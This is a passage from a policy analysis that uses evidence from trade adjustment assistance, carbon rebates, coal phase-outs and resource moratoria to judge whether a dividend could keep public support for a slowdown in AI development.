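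Between 2000 and 2004, voters punished the president less for trade-related job losses where the government had approved more of the harmed workers for assistance. Leibenluft adds that they punished him more where more workers had applied and been turned away. According to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a press summary of the research, these job losses reduced George W. Bush's vote share by between 0.2 and 4 percentage points in the affected counties. He lost about 180,000 votes this way, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost. Bush won the national vote by about 3 million, so the effect could have changed the result only in a close state.

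Places where officials approved more claims may have differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Officials were not neutral, either. Kim (2024), in *How Bureaucrats Represent Economic Interests*, found that investigators who did not yet have job security approved fewer petitions under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. *Policy and Politics*, which covers the same decisions, estimates that the chance of approval in Democratic states fell by about 10% when a Republican took over the White House. Margalit checked whether political bias in the approvals explained the result and concluded that it did not.

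Later researchers found a cleaner comparison. The Labor Department gave each petition to whichever investigator had room, and some investigators were much slower or stricter than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different treatment largely by chance. Balcazar and Lee used this to study delay. The law allowed 40 days for a decision, but the average in 2009 was 153 days. Petitions assigned to slower investigators took about 120 days longer than those assigned to faster ones.

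Balcazar and Lee found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade agreements, won a larger share of the 2016 vote in counties that happened to get slow investigators than he otherwise would have. The effect was stronger where unions were more active. In surveys of more than 200,000 people, union members in places with slow investigators trusted the government less and were less supportive of American involvement abroad. Other residents' views did not change in these ways, probably because they never heard about the delays. If a government announced an AI dividend at the start of a slowdown and paid it three years later, it would keep far more people waiting, and everyone would know about the delay.

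Prompt help seems to have reduced opposition to trade as well as anger at the government. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc found that counties with a history of successful petitions made fewer requests for tariffs and other protection, even after allowing for how hard imports had hit them. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Leibenluft also cites Ritchie and You, who found that Trump did slightly worse in both the 2016 primary and general election in counties where a larger share of petitions was approved.

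Not all the findings favor compensation. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that when the government announces help for laid-off workers, their neighbors learn that trade is closing local factories and may start to worry about their own jobs. Kim (2021), in *Bureaucratic Behavior in the Political Economy of Trade*, found that access to compensation won votes in areas that imports had hit hard, where people already knew about the damage, but not where the offer of help was more likely to alert them to it.

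This is a serious problem for a dividend that has to remind people why they are getting it. The losses from a slowdown would be hard to see, and a yearly payment labeled as compensation would draw attention to them. Calling the payment a share of the gains from existing AI would avoid this, but would also make it easier for a candidate to promise the same check without the slowdown.

Voters also respond differently to job losses with different causes. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses the notices that large employers must file before mass layoffs, whatever the reason for them. Counties with such layoffs moved toward the Democrats, but support for incumbents did not clearly change. In Margalit's study, voters blamed the president when they could attribute job losses to foreign competition. Voters could easily blame the government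 for losses from a slowdown, because it would have ordered the slowdown.

### How little reached the people who lost

Economists expected displaced workers to recover from import competition much faster than they did. Writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in 2025, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attribute the loss of 1.5 million to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to competition from China. The losses were small relative to the national labor market but fell heavily on the towns that made the same goods as China.

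Trade Adjustment Assistance was small compared with workers' losses. From 2004 to 2006, it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 a year per resident, while household wages fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for only 23 cents of the $58 increase, and disability benefits for about $8.

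Kim and Pelc's *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?* gives a figure for Trade Adjustment Assistance that is 1.7 to 3.3 times larger than an earlier estimate. The earlier estimate divided each state's spending among local areas in proportion to unemployment benefits, whereas Kim and Pelc used the addresses on the petitions. Even the corrected figure is less than 80 cents for every $1,000 of imports per worker.

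Kim and Pelc also found that equally hard-hit areas received very different amounts of help. Fewer people applied in districts whose members of Congress spoke or voted against the program, even when comparing members of the same party. Workers had to organize a group petition and show that trade had cost them their jobs, and many had never heard of the program. An automatic payment to every citizen would avoid both obstacles, since nobody would have to apply or prove a loss.

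Towns that lost jobs to imports changed how they voted, sometimes permanently. Counties that depended on industries exposed to the 1994 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada had historically voted Democratic, but they turned away from the party after President Clinton pushed the agreement through. By 2000, they gave Republicans most of their House votes. Government payments had made up for only a modest part of their losses. By contrast, after Congress gave China permanent normal trade status in 2000, the counties more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward the Democrats, but the shift faded after a few years.

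The United States hardly tried compensating workers, so this history cannot show that compensation fails. At best, the voting studies suggest that generous, prompt payments would have reduced the backlash. They do not show how large the payments would have had to be to prevent it.

### What the program did for its recipients

The workers who did get help probably benefited, though researchers have disagreed. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers over four years. Participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings by the end, but they had lost so much income while training that the program left society about $54,000 worse off per participant. Many had finished training in the middle of the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short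 to see the full benefit.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) followed about 300,000 workers over a longer period and used the chance assignment of investigators to compare workers who received help with similar workers who did not. Participants gave up roughly $10,000 of income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than the comparison group. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and the rest came from working more. In the hardest-hit areas, recipients were also more likely to move to another region or industry.

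The advantage faded, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. Hyman thinks the skills people learned went out of date. One reason he gives is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. He estimates that the program returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on what it spent, and considers this a lower bound.

A simpler form of help may have worked better for older workers. Since 2009, the program had paid workers over 50 part of their lost wages, up to $10,000, when they took a new job at lower pay. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. By Leibenluft's account, eligible workers were 8% to 17% more likely to have a job in the next two years and earned $18,000 more over four years. The government got back more in revenue than it spent.

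The program could therefore help the people it reached and still fail politically, because most of the people who lost out received nothing. Voters judge a policy partly by what happens to their neighbors, and in most towns that imports had hurt, few neighbors had benefited from the program.

### Where the comparison with a slowdown is weak

Trade compensation paid people to accept a change, whereas a slowdown dividend would pay them to go without one. A steelworker whose plant closes loses a wage and often a place in the community, while a voter in a slowdown would miss out on a raise. Research on loss aversion suggests that losing something hurts more than missing out on a gain of the same size. The voter could therefore be satisfied with a much smaller payment than the steelworker needed, so the failure of trade compensation may make winning consent for a slowdown look harder than it is.

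The voter's loss is also harder to measure. A lost wage is a known amount, and the worker has no further claim once the government has replaced it, but there is no such limit on the gain a voter thinks they are giving up.

Trade has identifiable losers, even if the United States was bad at finding them, so a government can give each one a lot without spending much overall. Hyman puts the average benefit at about $25,000 a year during training. At that rate, helping 50,000 trainees would cost $1.25 billion a year. Divided among all Americans, the same money would come to less than $4 each.

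Most people who lose from a delay in AI will not know it. Someone whose illness would have been cured sooner without the delay cannot petition for assistance, and neither can someone who would have founded a company had AI advanced faster. A universal dividend would reach these people without having to identify them, but most of the money would go to people who had lost little. The few losers a government could identify, such as workers who build data centers, might need larger, separate payments. For them, payments to coal regions may be a better guide than trade compensation, because governments made those payments as part of deliberately closing an industry.

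Workers who lost from trade also had less power than the voters a slowdown would depend on. They were a minority concentrated in a few regions, and Congress could outvote them for decades before their anger changed national policy. A slowdown could not last that long against the wishes of a majority. If compensation for a slowdown were as slow and small as compensation for trade, voters might turn against the policy at the next election instead of a generation later.

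## Whether rebates and regional payments bought support for climate policy

Climate policy is a better test of whether payments can win support for a policy than American trade compensation, which reached very few people. Canada, Switzerland and Austria each put a price on carbon emissions and sent money back to nearly every household, without asking anyone to prove a loss. Most Canadian households got back more than they paid. The payments still won much less support than economists had expected, and Canada and Austria ended them in 2025.

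### Why most households gain

A carbon tax charges a fixed amount for each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases, which makes gasoline and heating more expensive. If the government splits the revenue equally, people who emit less than average get back more than they pay. For example, if five people emit 50 tons a year between them and the tax is $50 a ton, each gets $500 back, and anyone who emits less than 10 tons pays less than that in tax.

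| Person | Tons emitted | Tax paid | Rebate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $200 | $500 | +$300 |
| B | 6 | $300 | $500 | +$200 |
| C | 8 | $400 | $500 | +$100 |
| D | 12 | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
| E | 20 | $1,000 | $500 | −$500 |

Three of the five gain, because the heaviest emitter pulls the average up to 10 tons while the person in the middle emits only 8. Everyone still has a reason to cut back, because in a country of millions, someone who emits a ton less saves $50 in tax and gets practically the same rebate.

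In *The role of rebates in public support for carbon taxes*, Fremstad, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) estimated that a carbon tax of $230 a ton in the United States would cost the median three-person household $507 a month in higher prices. The household would receive $559 a month in rebates, leaving it $52 ahead. On average, households in the bottom three-fifths by income would gain.

Economists thought rebates would solve the main political problem with carbon taxes. Fremstad and colleagues cite estimates that Americans are willing to pay only $162 to $177 a year to cut emissions, about what a tax of $10 a ton would cost the median household. With a rebate, the typical household would pay nothing overall. More than 3,500 American economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, have signed a public statement supporting a carbon tax with equal rebates. Some researchers also hoped that people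 would get used to regular payments and defend the tax that funded them, and the case for an AI dividend rests on the same hope.

Surveys suggested that rebates would raise support for carbon taxes. When Fremstad and colleagues showed Americans their estimated costs, 58% supported a $50 tax and 50% supported a $230 tax. When they also showed the estimated rebates, support for both rose to about 70%. In Switzerland, the rebate raised support by about 12 points, to 57% for the lower tax and 47% for the higher one. *Akzeptanz von CO2-Bepreisung steigt bei Rückverteilung der Einnahmen* (2024), from the Berlin climate research institute MCC, summarizes a review of surveys, which found that returning the revenue in any form made carbon pricing more acceptable. Spending it on climate-friendly investment was popular, while equal payments to everyone needed more explanation.

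### What people noticed

In 2019, Canada introduced a charge of C$20 a ton in provinces without a strong enough carbon price of their own. It planned to raise the charge to C$50 by 2022, and later planned a further rise to C$170 by 2030. Households got the money back as a credit on one adult's income tax return. According to iNFOnews' *Is carbon pricing a politically feasible climate policy?*, Parliament's budget officer found that eight in ten families received more than they paid.

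The political scientists Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen surveyed the same Canadians five times to see whether the rebates changed their minds. The first survey was in February 2019, before the carbon charge began, and the last was in May 2020. In July 2019, after nearly everyone had filed a tax return, 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received a rebate. The researchers also asked respondents how much they thought they had received.

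| Province | Average rebate | Average that people thought they received |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | C$444 | C$268 |
| Ontario | C$217 | C$149 |
| Alberta | None | C$83 |
| British Columbia | None | C$63 |
| Quebec | None | C$54 |

Ontarians who knew they had received a rebate underestimated it by 9% on average, so most of the province's overall underestimate came from people who had not noticed the money. In Saskatchewan, even those who knew about the rebate underestimated it by 29%. People in the other three provinces thought they had received a rebate, though those provinces had none.

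Over the whole period, support for carbon pricing hardly changed in Ontario. In Saskatchewan it rose five points, to 32%.

The researchers then tried to correct people's beliefs by showing half of 605 respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return with the true rebate marked. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the charge. They also became less likely to think the rebate covered their costs, with Conservative voters accounting for most of that change. This may be because an exact figure looks small to someone who has been imagining a large cost.

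Switzerland has rebated carbon tax revenue since 2008 as a discount on health insurance premiums. In 2019, the discount was 5.35 francs a month for every resident. The same researchers surveyed 1,050 Swiss residents that December and found that only 12% knew the revenue went back to the public, and 85% did not know about the discount. The researchers asked half of the respondents to pause the survey and find their insurance form, then showed them where the discount appeared on a sample form. This raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it did not raise support for a higher tax, even one that would add only three centimes to the price of a liter of heating oil.

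The Swiss result is fairly encouraging for a slowdown, because public consent requires voters to keep an existing policy, not to make it stricter. The Canadian result is more worrying because Canada's carbon charge was new and politically contested, as a slowdown would be, and learning the true amount of the rebate did not increase support.

### How Canada and Austria stopped paying

Canada's rebates grew as the carbon charge rose. For 2024–25, a family of four was due to receive C$1,800 in Alberta and C$1,120 in Ontario, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Government announces Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024). But support for carbon pricing fell from 65% in December 2021 to 63% a year later and 46% in October 2023, according to government research in the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*.

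The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax," and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned after a crisis in the Liberal Party. His successor, Mark Carney, set the consumer carbon charge to zero from April 1, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) announced a final rebate from April 22, worth up to C$456 for a family of four. The Liberals won the general election on April 28, though President Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada had changed the campaign.

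Economists had hoped that people who received rebates would protect carbon pricing, but in Canada, the clearest test, few fought to keep their rebates. *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) found that officials and think tanks defended carbon pricing, but no grassroots movement did. One reason may be that Canadians stopped paying the charge when they stopped receiving the rebate, so a typical family lost only the difference between the two. An AI dividend would not come out of voters' fuel bills, so losing it would cost them the full amount and might provoke more resistance.

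Austria ended its payments to residents but kept its carbon tax. It began charging €30 a ton in October 2022 and introduced a yearly payment, the Klimabonus, for everyone who had lived in the country for at least six months. In 2024, adults received between €145 in cities with excellent public transport and €290 in rural areas, and children received half. RNE's *Regionales Klimageld in Deutschland* (2025), a study for Germany's sustainability council, put the planned cost of the 2024 bonus at €1.49 billion, about €210 million more than the expected carbon price revenue.

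In 2025, Austria's new government needed to cut the budget deficit. Lawmakers amended the law so that the climate bonus covered only 2022 to 2024, according to the Environment Ministry's *Klimabonus*. The Finance Ministry's *Marterbauer Reorganising public finances* said that abolishing the bonus and cutting subsidies would together save €3.3 billion over two years. Meanwhile, the carbon price rose from €45 to €55 a ton. The news site Vienna.at pointed out that ending the bonus without a replacement would amount to a tax increase, and its *After Climate Bonus End* reported plans to compensate commuters from 2026.

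Austria's decision shows that a government can keep its limits, go on selling permits and stop sending the checks. This is a weakness in funding an AI dividend through permit auctions, which seemed the safest form because ending the limits on AI would also end the money. If the slowdown continued after the dividend stopped, it would have to rely on whatever support it had without payments.

### France and the belief in losing

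French voters rejected a carbon dividend before they had ever received one. France had been raising its carbon tax, and in late 2018 protesters in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government then abandoned its plan for steep further increases, as Douenne and Fabre recount.

Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, asked a representative sample of French people about a carbon tax that would return all revenue equally to every adult. Douenne reports that about 70% of households would gain money, but only 10% of respondents approved. Most of those who would gain thought they would lose. Respondents also wrongly believed that the policy would hurt the poor more than the rich and do little for the environment.

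Estimates in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre 2020), an earlier version of the paper, suggest that correcting all three beliefs would produce majority approval. But new information convinced only a small minority, and people revised their beliefs more readily when the news was bad. People opposed the tax because they expected to lose from it, but opposing it also led them to expect a loss.

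The survey took place just after the protests, when opinion was probably at its worst, and respondents were judging a proposed dividend, not one they had received. The result is still a serious problem for an AI dividend. French households could at least compare their fuel bills with the dividend, but voters in a slowdown would have no bill showing what they had lost, so opponents could exaggerate the loss much more easily.

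### Whether bad labels were to blame

Supporters of rebates argue that Canada handled them so badly that its experience hardly counts. When it began depositing rebates into bank accounts in 2022, banks labeled them with phrases such as "federal payment" and "EFT Canada," according to CTV News' *Ottawa to force banks to call carbon rebate a carbon rebate*. The environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, admitted that the government had assumed people knew they were getting the money. In 2024, the government changed the law to make banks use its label. The Government of Canada's *Latest Canada Carbon Rebate delivering financial boost for Canadians* (2025) told people that all banks now had to name the rebate properly, only months before the rebate ended.

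Drivers, by contrast, could easily see the cost. Ontario's government, which opposed the charge, made gas stations put up stickers showing that the charge added 4.4 cents to a liter of gasoline, without mentioning the rebate. Mildenberger told reporters that people see the cost of carbon pricing immediately but the benefits only in the long run.

Australia made a similar mistake when it introduced a carbon price in 2012. The government also cut income taxes and helped poorer households with energy bills, but Logg-Scarvell found that it failed to connect this help to the carbon price. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to repeal the price and keep the first round of tax cuts, and he did both. Voters could get rid of the policy and keep most of the compensation, and an opponent of a slowdown would want to make the same offer.

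Labels clearly affected what people knew, but the evidence that they affected support is much weaker. The Canadian experiment gave people a strong label, their own rebate on their own tax return, and support did not rise. Austria gave its payment a clear name and deposited more than 90% of it directly into bank accounts, but RNE cites a survey in which only 42% would accept a higher carbon price in return for a larger bonus. That survey took place while prices were rising quickly, and RNE found no full study of how the bonus affected support for the carbon price.

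A visible payment can also start new arguments. Two Austrian parties objected that the bonus went to every legal resident, including recent immigrants, and some people thought it unfair that rural residents received more than city dwellers. Limiting an AI dividend to citizens would avoid the first argument, but people would still notice who else was getting money.

### Whether the payments came too late

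Canadian households claimed their first carbon rebates on the tax returns they filed in spring 2019, around the time the charge began, but the government was slow to make the rebates noticeable. The Globe and Mail's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover* notes that the government paid them once a year until July 2022, then switched to quarterly payments with obscure labels, and argues that monthly payments would have kept reminding people of the money. *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*, by Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, which had campaigned for rebates, also says the money was hard to notice in the early years, when it was part of a tax form. It also blames later exemptions for home heating oil, which made the policy harder to explain.

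More frequent payments did not prevent a fall in support for carbon pricing. In polls, support stayed almost level through 2022 and then dropped 17 points in ten months, after the switch to quarterly payments. Inflation was high, the carbon charge was rising, and a new Conservative leader was making its repeal a central promise. The drop might have been larger without quarterly payments.

By March 2024, the government was testing advertisements on about 3,000 people to see which best explained the rebate. That was five years after the charge began and a year before it ended. A government planning an AI dividend could run the same tests before a slowdown.

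### Whether party conflict overwhelmed the payments

The evidence for party conflict is stronger. In May 2020, 75% of Liberal voters in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan, the figures were 81% and 13%. People with the same financial interest in the rebate therefore judged the policy very differently. Conservatives also gave lower estimates of their rebates.

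Fremstad and colleagues gave half of their respondents short political messages from both sides of the carbon tax debate. Among Americans who saw the messages, the rebate's effect on support was smaller and no longer statistically significant, mainly because it disappeared among poorer people, who had the most to gain. Independents still responded to the rebate. With only about 180 Americans in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of several points. Among Swiss respondents who saw the messages, the rebate's effect disappeared.

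In the study's Swiss survey, 47% supported the high tax and rebate, close to the result of a real vote. In a June 2021 referendum, 48.4% of voters supported a law that would have raised the maximum tax to a similar level and roughly doubled the yearly rebate to $182 a person.

Opponents in Canada could also cite an official estimate. In 2023, the parliamentary budget officer estimated that most households would lose money by 2030 once lower wages and investment income were counted as well as the tax itself. The office later admitted that it had wrongly included the effects of a separate carbon price for industry, and its corrected figures showed smaller losses. Both sides could still cite the office, supporters for its estimate of the tax and rebate alone and opponents for its estimate that included the wider economy. A slowdown would invite the same dispute, because most of its cost would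 be lost growth.

Logg-Scarvell concludes that politicians led the opposition in both Canada and Australia, often with misleading claims, but that many people's fears were genuine. DW's *How not to sell a climate policy* (2025) argues that governments might do better by changing how they present and finance such policies. Party conflict explains why rebates failed, but any AI slowdown would face organized opposition too, so this explanation gives little reason to expect that an AI dividend would succeed.

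Canada's carbon pricing won more reliable support from a small group of large companies with a clear stake in the policy than from millions of households with a rebate. The government put the companies under a separate pricing system designed to protect their ability to compete, and repeatedly adjusted the rules to make compliance easier. Many came to accept this system, and some argued for keeping it because they wanted predictable rules. The industrial price survived when the consumer charge ended.

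### Spain's agreement with its coal regions

Governments have also offered much larger sums to the few places that a climate policy hurts most. In October 2018, Spain's new Socialist government agreed with unions and coal companies to close 28 mines in three provinces by the end of 2019. About 1,700 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. The rest would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining. The government also promised €250 million for the affected towns through 2027.

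Six months later, Spain held a general election. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared 108 municipalities in or near the mining areas with 416 others in the same provinces. The Socialists' vote share rose 1.8 percentage points more in the first group, even though the party had just agreed to close the areas' main industry. Voters usually punish a government for local job losses, as they did American presidents for jobs lost to foreign competition.

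The payments to individuals probably did not explain the effect, because it was no larger in towns where more people worked as miners. It was larger in Asturias, where about 31% of mining workers belonged to unions, compared with about 20% in the other two provinces. During the negotiations, the unions held local meetings to explain the agreement, and they endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. People seem to have trusted the deal because they already trusted the unions that negotiated it.

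That part of the evidence is less certain because it compares one province with two others that may differ in many ways. But the vote took place before the towns had received most of the money, so voters were rewarding the promise of money. French respondents, by contrast, did not believe a payment would leave them better off.

The Spanish mines were also in a weak position because they depended on subsidies, and European Union rules required any uncompetitive mine that had received them to close by the end of 2018. Miners were therefore choosing between a good closure package and a worse one. Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in* reports that coal's share of Spanish electricity then fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022.

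### Germany's coal exit

Germany spent far more. In 2018, it set up a commission of industry, unions, environmental groups and regional representatives, which recommended ending coal power by 2038. In 2020, parliament passed laws to do this. The government agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the two main operators of lignite (brown coal) plants. It also promised the mining regions up to €40 billion by 2038 and set aside up to about €5 billion for older workers who lost their jobs.

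| | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What would close | 28 coal mines by the end of 2019 | All coal power by 2038 at the latest |
| Direct jobs affected | About 1,700 | About 20,000 in lignite |
| Money for the regions | €250 million | Up to €40 billion |
| Regional money per direct job | About €150,000 | About €2 million |

Lusatia, the lignite region on the Polish border, was due to get about €17 billion of the regional money. Spread over its roughly 1.1 million residents and 18 years, that is around €850 per person a year, comparable to the most generous AI dividend a slowdown could probably fund at first. But the money pays for projects such as roads, research institutes and a large rail maintenance works in Cottbus, which opened in 2024, rather than going to residents as cash.

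The money has not clearly won political support. In the 2025 federal election, the AfD, a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, won more than 40% of the vote in the Lusatian constituency of Görlitz. The party also won most of the rest of eastern Germany, including places without mines, so this result cannot show whether the money reduced people's anger. But even €2 million per job did not guarantee the support that Spain won with far less money.

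Paying the operators worked better, at least in getting plants to close. Germany held reverse auctions for hard-coal plants, in which owners bid the smallest payment they would accept to shut down. In the first auction, in 2020, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million, well below the government's maximum offer. Many of those plants were already struggling to make money. A government could use a similar auction to pay AI companies to retire training clusters, but companies that expected huge profits from their next model would demand much more.

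### What voters credit

How much a dividend counts in the consent condition depends on how much of it voters notice. These experiences suggest that it also depends on whether they expect it to continue. The condition becomes

c · p · D + S ≥ G

where c is the share of the payment that the voter notices and credits to the policy, and p is how likely they think it is that the government will keep paying. In Saskatchewan, people thought they had received about 60% of the true amount. If c is 0.6 and p is 0.75, a $1,000 dividend counts for only $450. The voter who needed $500 to support the slowdown in its first year would then oppose it.

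The government could close that gap by raising the payment to about $1,110, which would cost an extra $38 billion a year for 340 million people. It could instead raise c to 0.67 by sending clearly labeled checks, which would cost very little. Raising p would be harder because it depends on whether voters trust future governments, and Austria's experience shows why they might not.

The Canadian experiment is a reason to doubt that better labels would be enough. People who learned the true size of their rebate raised their estimate of what they received (D) but became more convinced that the policy cost them money overall, as if they had also raised their estimate of what they lost (G). A slowdown would have the advantage of not adding a visible charge to every tank of gas, but the government could not give each household a credible estimate of its costs.

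Targeted payments could cost much less than a dividend. Suppose a slowdown put 100,000 data center builders and other workers out of a job, and the government spent as much per lost job on their communities as Spain did. That would cost €15 billion over eight years, or less than €6 a year per American. The payments might stop the people with the most to lose from organizing against the slowdown, though they would not replace a dividend for everyone else.

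Spain's miners, though, accepted terms for a closure that was coming anyway. A data center builder would know that the next Congress could end the slowdown and bring the job back. That worker might take the money and still vote for a candidate who promised to end the slowdown.

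## Whether payments made resource moratoria last

A moratorium is easier to reverse than a permanent mine closure, because the oil, fish or forest it protects is still there and anyone can propose using it the next year. A capability slowdown would have the same weakness, because someone could propose ending it at every election.

The hope that dividend recipients would defend a slowdown rests on policy feedback, political scientists' finding that government programs create constituencies that then protect them. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." The standard example is Social Security, the American pension program. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell showed that poorer retirees, who depend on it most, were more likely than richer ones to take political action over it, although poorer people are usually less politically active.

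Those retirees were defending their own payments. A slowdown would need people to defend the restriction that comes with the payment, and they can support one without the other.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, if other countries paid Ecuador for part of the lost revenue. The oil is in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields. Correa asked for $3.6 billion, roughly half of what drilling would have brought in, according to National Geographic (2013). That was about $4 a barrel, or $9 for each ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT Initiative* describes the trust fund that Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme set up in 2010 to hold the money.

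By August 2013, Ecuador had received $13.3 million, which was 0.37% of the target and less than two cents a barrel. The fundraising campaign had cost $7.3 million. Correa said "The world has failed us" (*Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme*, 2013) and asked the National Assembly to allow drilling. The offer had lasted six years, and oil production began in 2016.

Foreign governments had weak reasons to pay, because every country would benefit from the lower emissions whether or not it contributed. Germany, an early supporter, backed away in 2010, partly because its development minister did not want to set a precedent of paying countries to leave oil in the ground. Donors also faced the commitment problem that had weakened promises to workers hurt by trade, since any later president could decide to drill. The Yasuní donors had a harder task than the fund that helped countries give up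 CFCs, because they had to replace lost income rather than pay for substitutes that did the same work.

Most Ecuadorians supported the plan. In 2013, the campaign group Amazon Watch cited polls in which 90% wanted to leave the oil in the ground. But the money would have gone to the government, which also decided when to end the deal. Campaigners gathered signatures for a referendum, but election officials rejected so many that the vote did not take place for another ten years.

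On August 20, 2023, 58% of voters chose to end drilling in the block, although nobody had offered to pay them. The vote was a harder test than the earlier polls because the block was already producing oil, so ending drilling meant losing existing income. In Orellana, the province that contains the block, a majority voted to keep drilling. The national result supports the view that the public may not need to be paid to accept a moratorium, even in a country much poorer than the United States.

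Ecuador's government has done very little to end oil drilling in Yasuní. The constitutional court gave the state oil company, Petroecuador, one year to remove its equipment. Mining Weekly's *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve* reported that the company closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024, days after the deadline, under a plan that would take about five and a half years. AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025) reported that it had closed 10 wells by the end of 2024 and planned to close 48 more in 2025. In May 2026, the Waorani leader Juan Bay said in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026) that the count was still 10. At the average pace since August 2023, when the one-year period began, closing the remaining wells would take about 65 years.

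Court rulings have done little to stop the oil production. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025) cites state data showing that the block still produced about 44,000 barrels a day in the first half of 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to stop production to protect two Indigenous peoples who live in isolation nearby. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Government Defies Court Ordered Oil Ban* (2026) found that Ecuador was not complying in March, and Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) reports that the oil was still flowing in September.

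Ecuador's government delayed closing the block largely because it needed the oil revenue. The block supplied about 12% of Petroecuador's output in early 2025. Mongabay's *Ecuador government weighs delaying closure of controversial ITT oil block* (2024) reported that officials had argued a year earlier for waiting at least a year, so that the economy could adjust to losses that might reach billions of dollars. Paying voters would not have replaced the government's lost revenue. A government that came to rely on taxes from AI companies, or on income from owning their shares, could likewise accept a popular vote for a slowdown and then take years to enforce it.

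### Newfoundland's cod

Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador on July 2, 1992, after one of the world's largest fish stocks collapsed. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, said a two-year ban would be enough for the cod to recover. The government offered C$225 a week to the fishers and plant workers who would lose their income, about 19,000 people by its first estimate. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) describes furious fishermen trying to get into Crosbie's press conference while police hurried him down a back staircase.

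More generous programs soon replaced the first payments. The largest, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), began in 1994 with a budget of C$1.9 billion and served about 40,000 people in five provinces, at a cost of around C$47,000 per person. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Recent Account of Canada’s Atlantic Cod Fishery* puts federal spending on income support, industry adjustment and regional development at C$3.9 billion between 1992 and 2001.

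For many recipients, the program replaced all the income they had lost. A 1997 audit, *Human Resources Development Canada*, cites an estimate that their median income was C$14,721 in 1995, compared with C$14,668 in the four years before the closure. To move recipients out of the industry, the government made payments conditional on retraining, job counseling or similar activities. Officials expected 10% of recipients to give up their benefits each year, but only 0.5% had done so by March 1997, nearly three years in. With the budget running out, the government dropped the condition in November 1995 and ended the retraining in August 1996 to keep paying benefits.

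The payments also left people attached to fishing. According to Human Resources Development Canada's official evaluation, *The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)*, 27% of recipients had replaced most of their cod income by 1996. Nine in ten of those were catching or processing other species, and the vast majority of people who had moved to other fisheries intended to return if the cod fishery reopened. The aid created a constituency, as policy feedback theory predicts, but its members wanted to fish again.

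Pressure to reopen began early. In 1998, the government allowed a small catch near the shore, and boats took about 24,000 tonnes over five years. The harvest did more damage than officials had expected, so they closed the fishery again in 2003. An all-party Newfoundland committee had asked them not to close it, at least until they had a full rebuilding program, according to *Northern Cod* by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans. In 2017, the fisheries department advised keeping catches as low as possible, while the fishers' union called for significant increases, according to the chronology in Memorial University's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*.

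The moratorium still lasted 32 years, far longer than the payments, though small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. The payments helped families through the first decade, but the moratorium lasted mainly because there were so few cod. Scientists later estimated that the stock in 2005 was about 1% of the level below which it risked serious harm. Other work also replaced the old fishery. Schrank and Roy report that snow crab and shrimp made the province's catch worth more than before the collapse, while oil extraction grew to about a third of its economy by 2011. Many people also left, and the population fell by 11% in 15 years.

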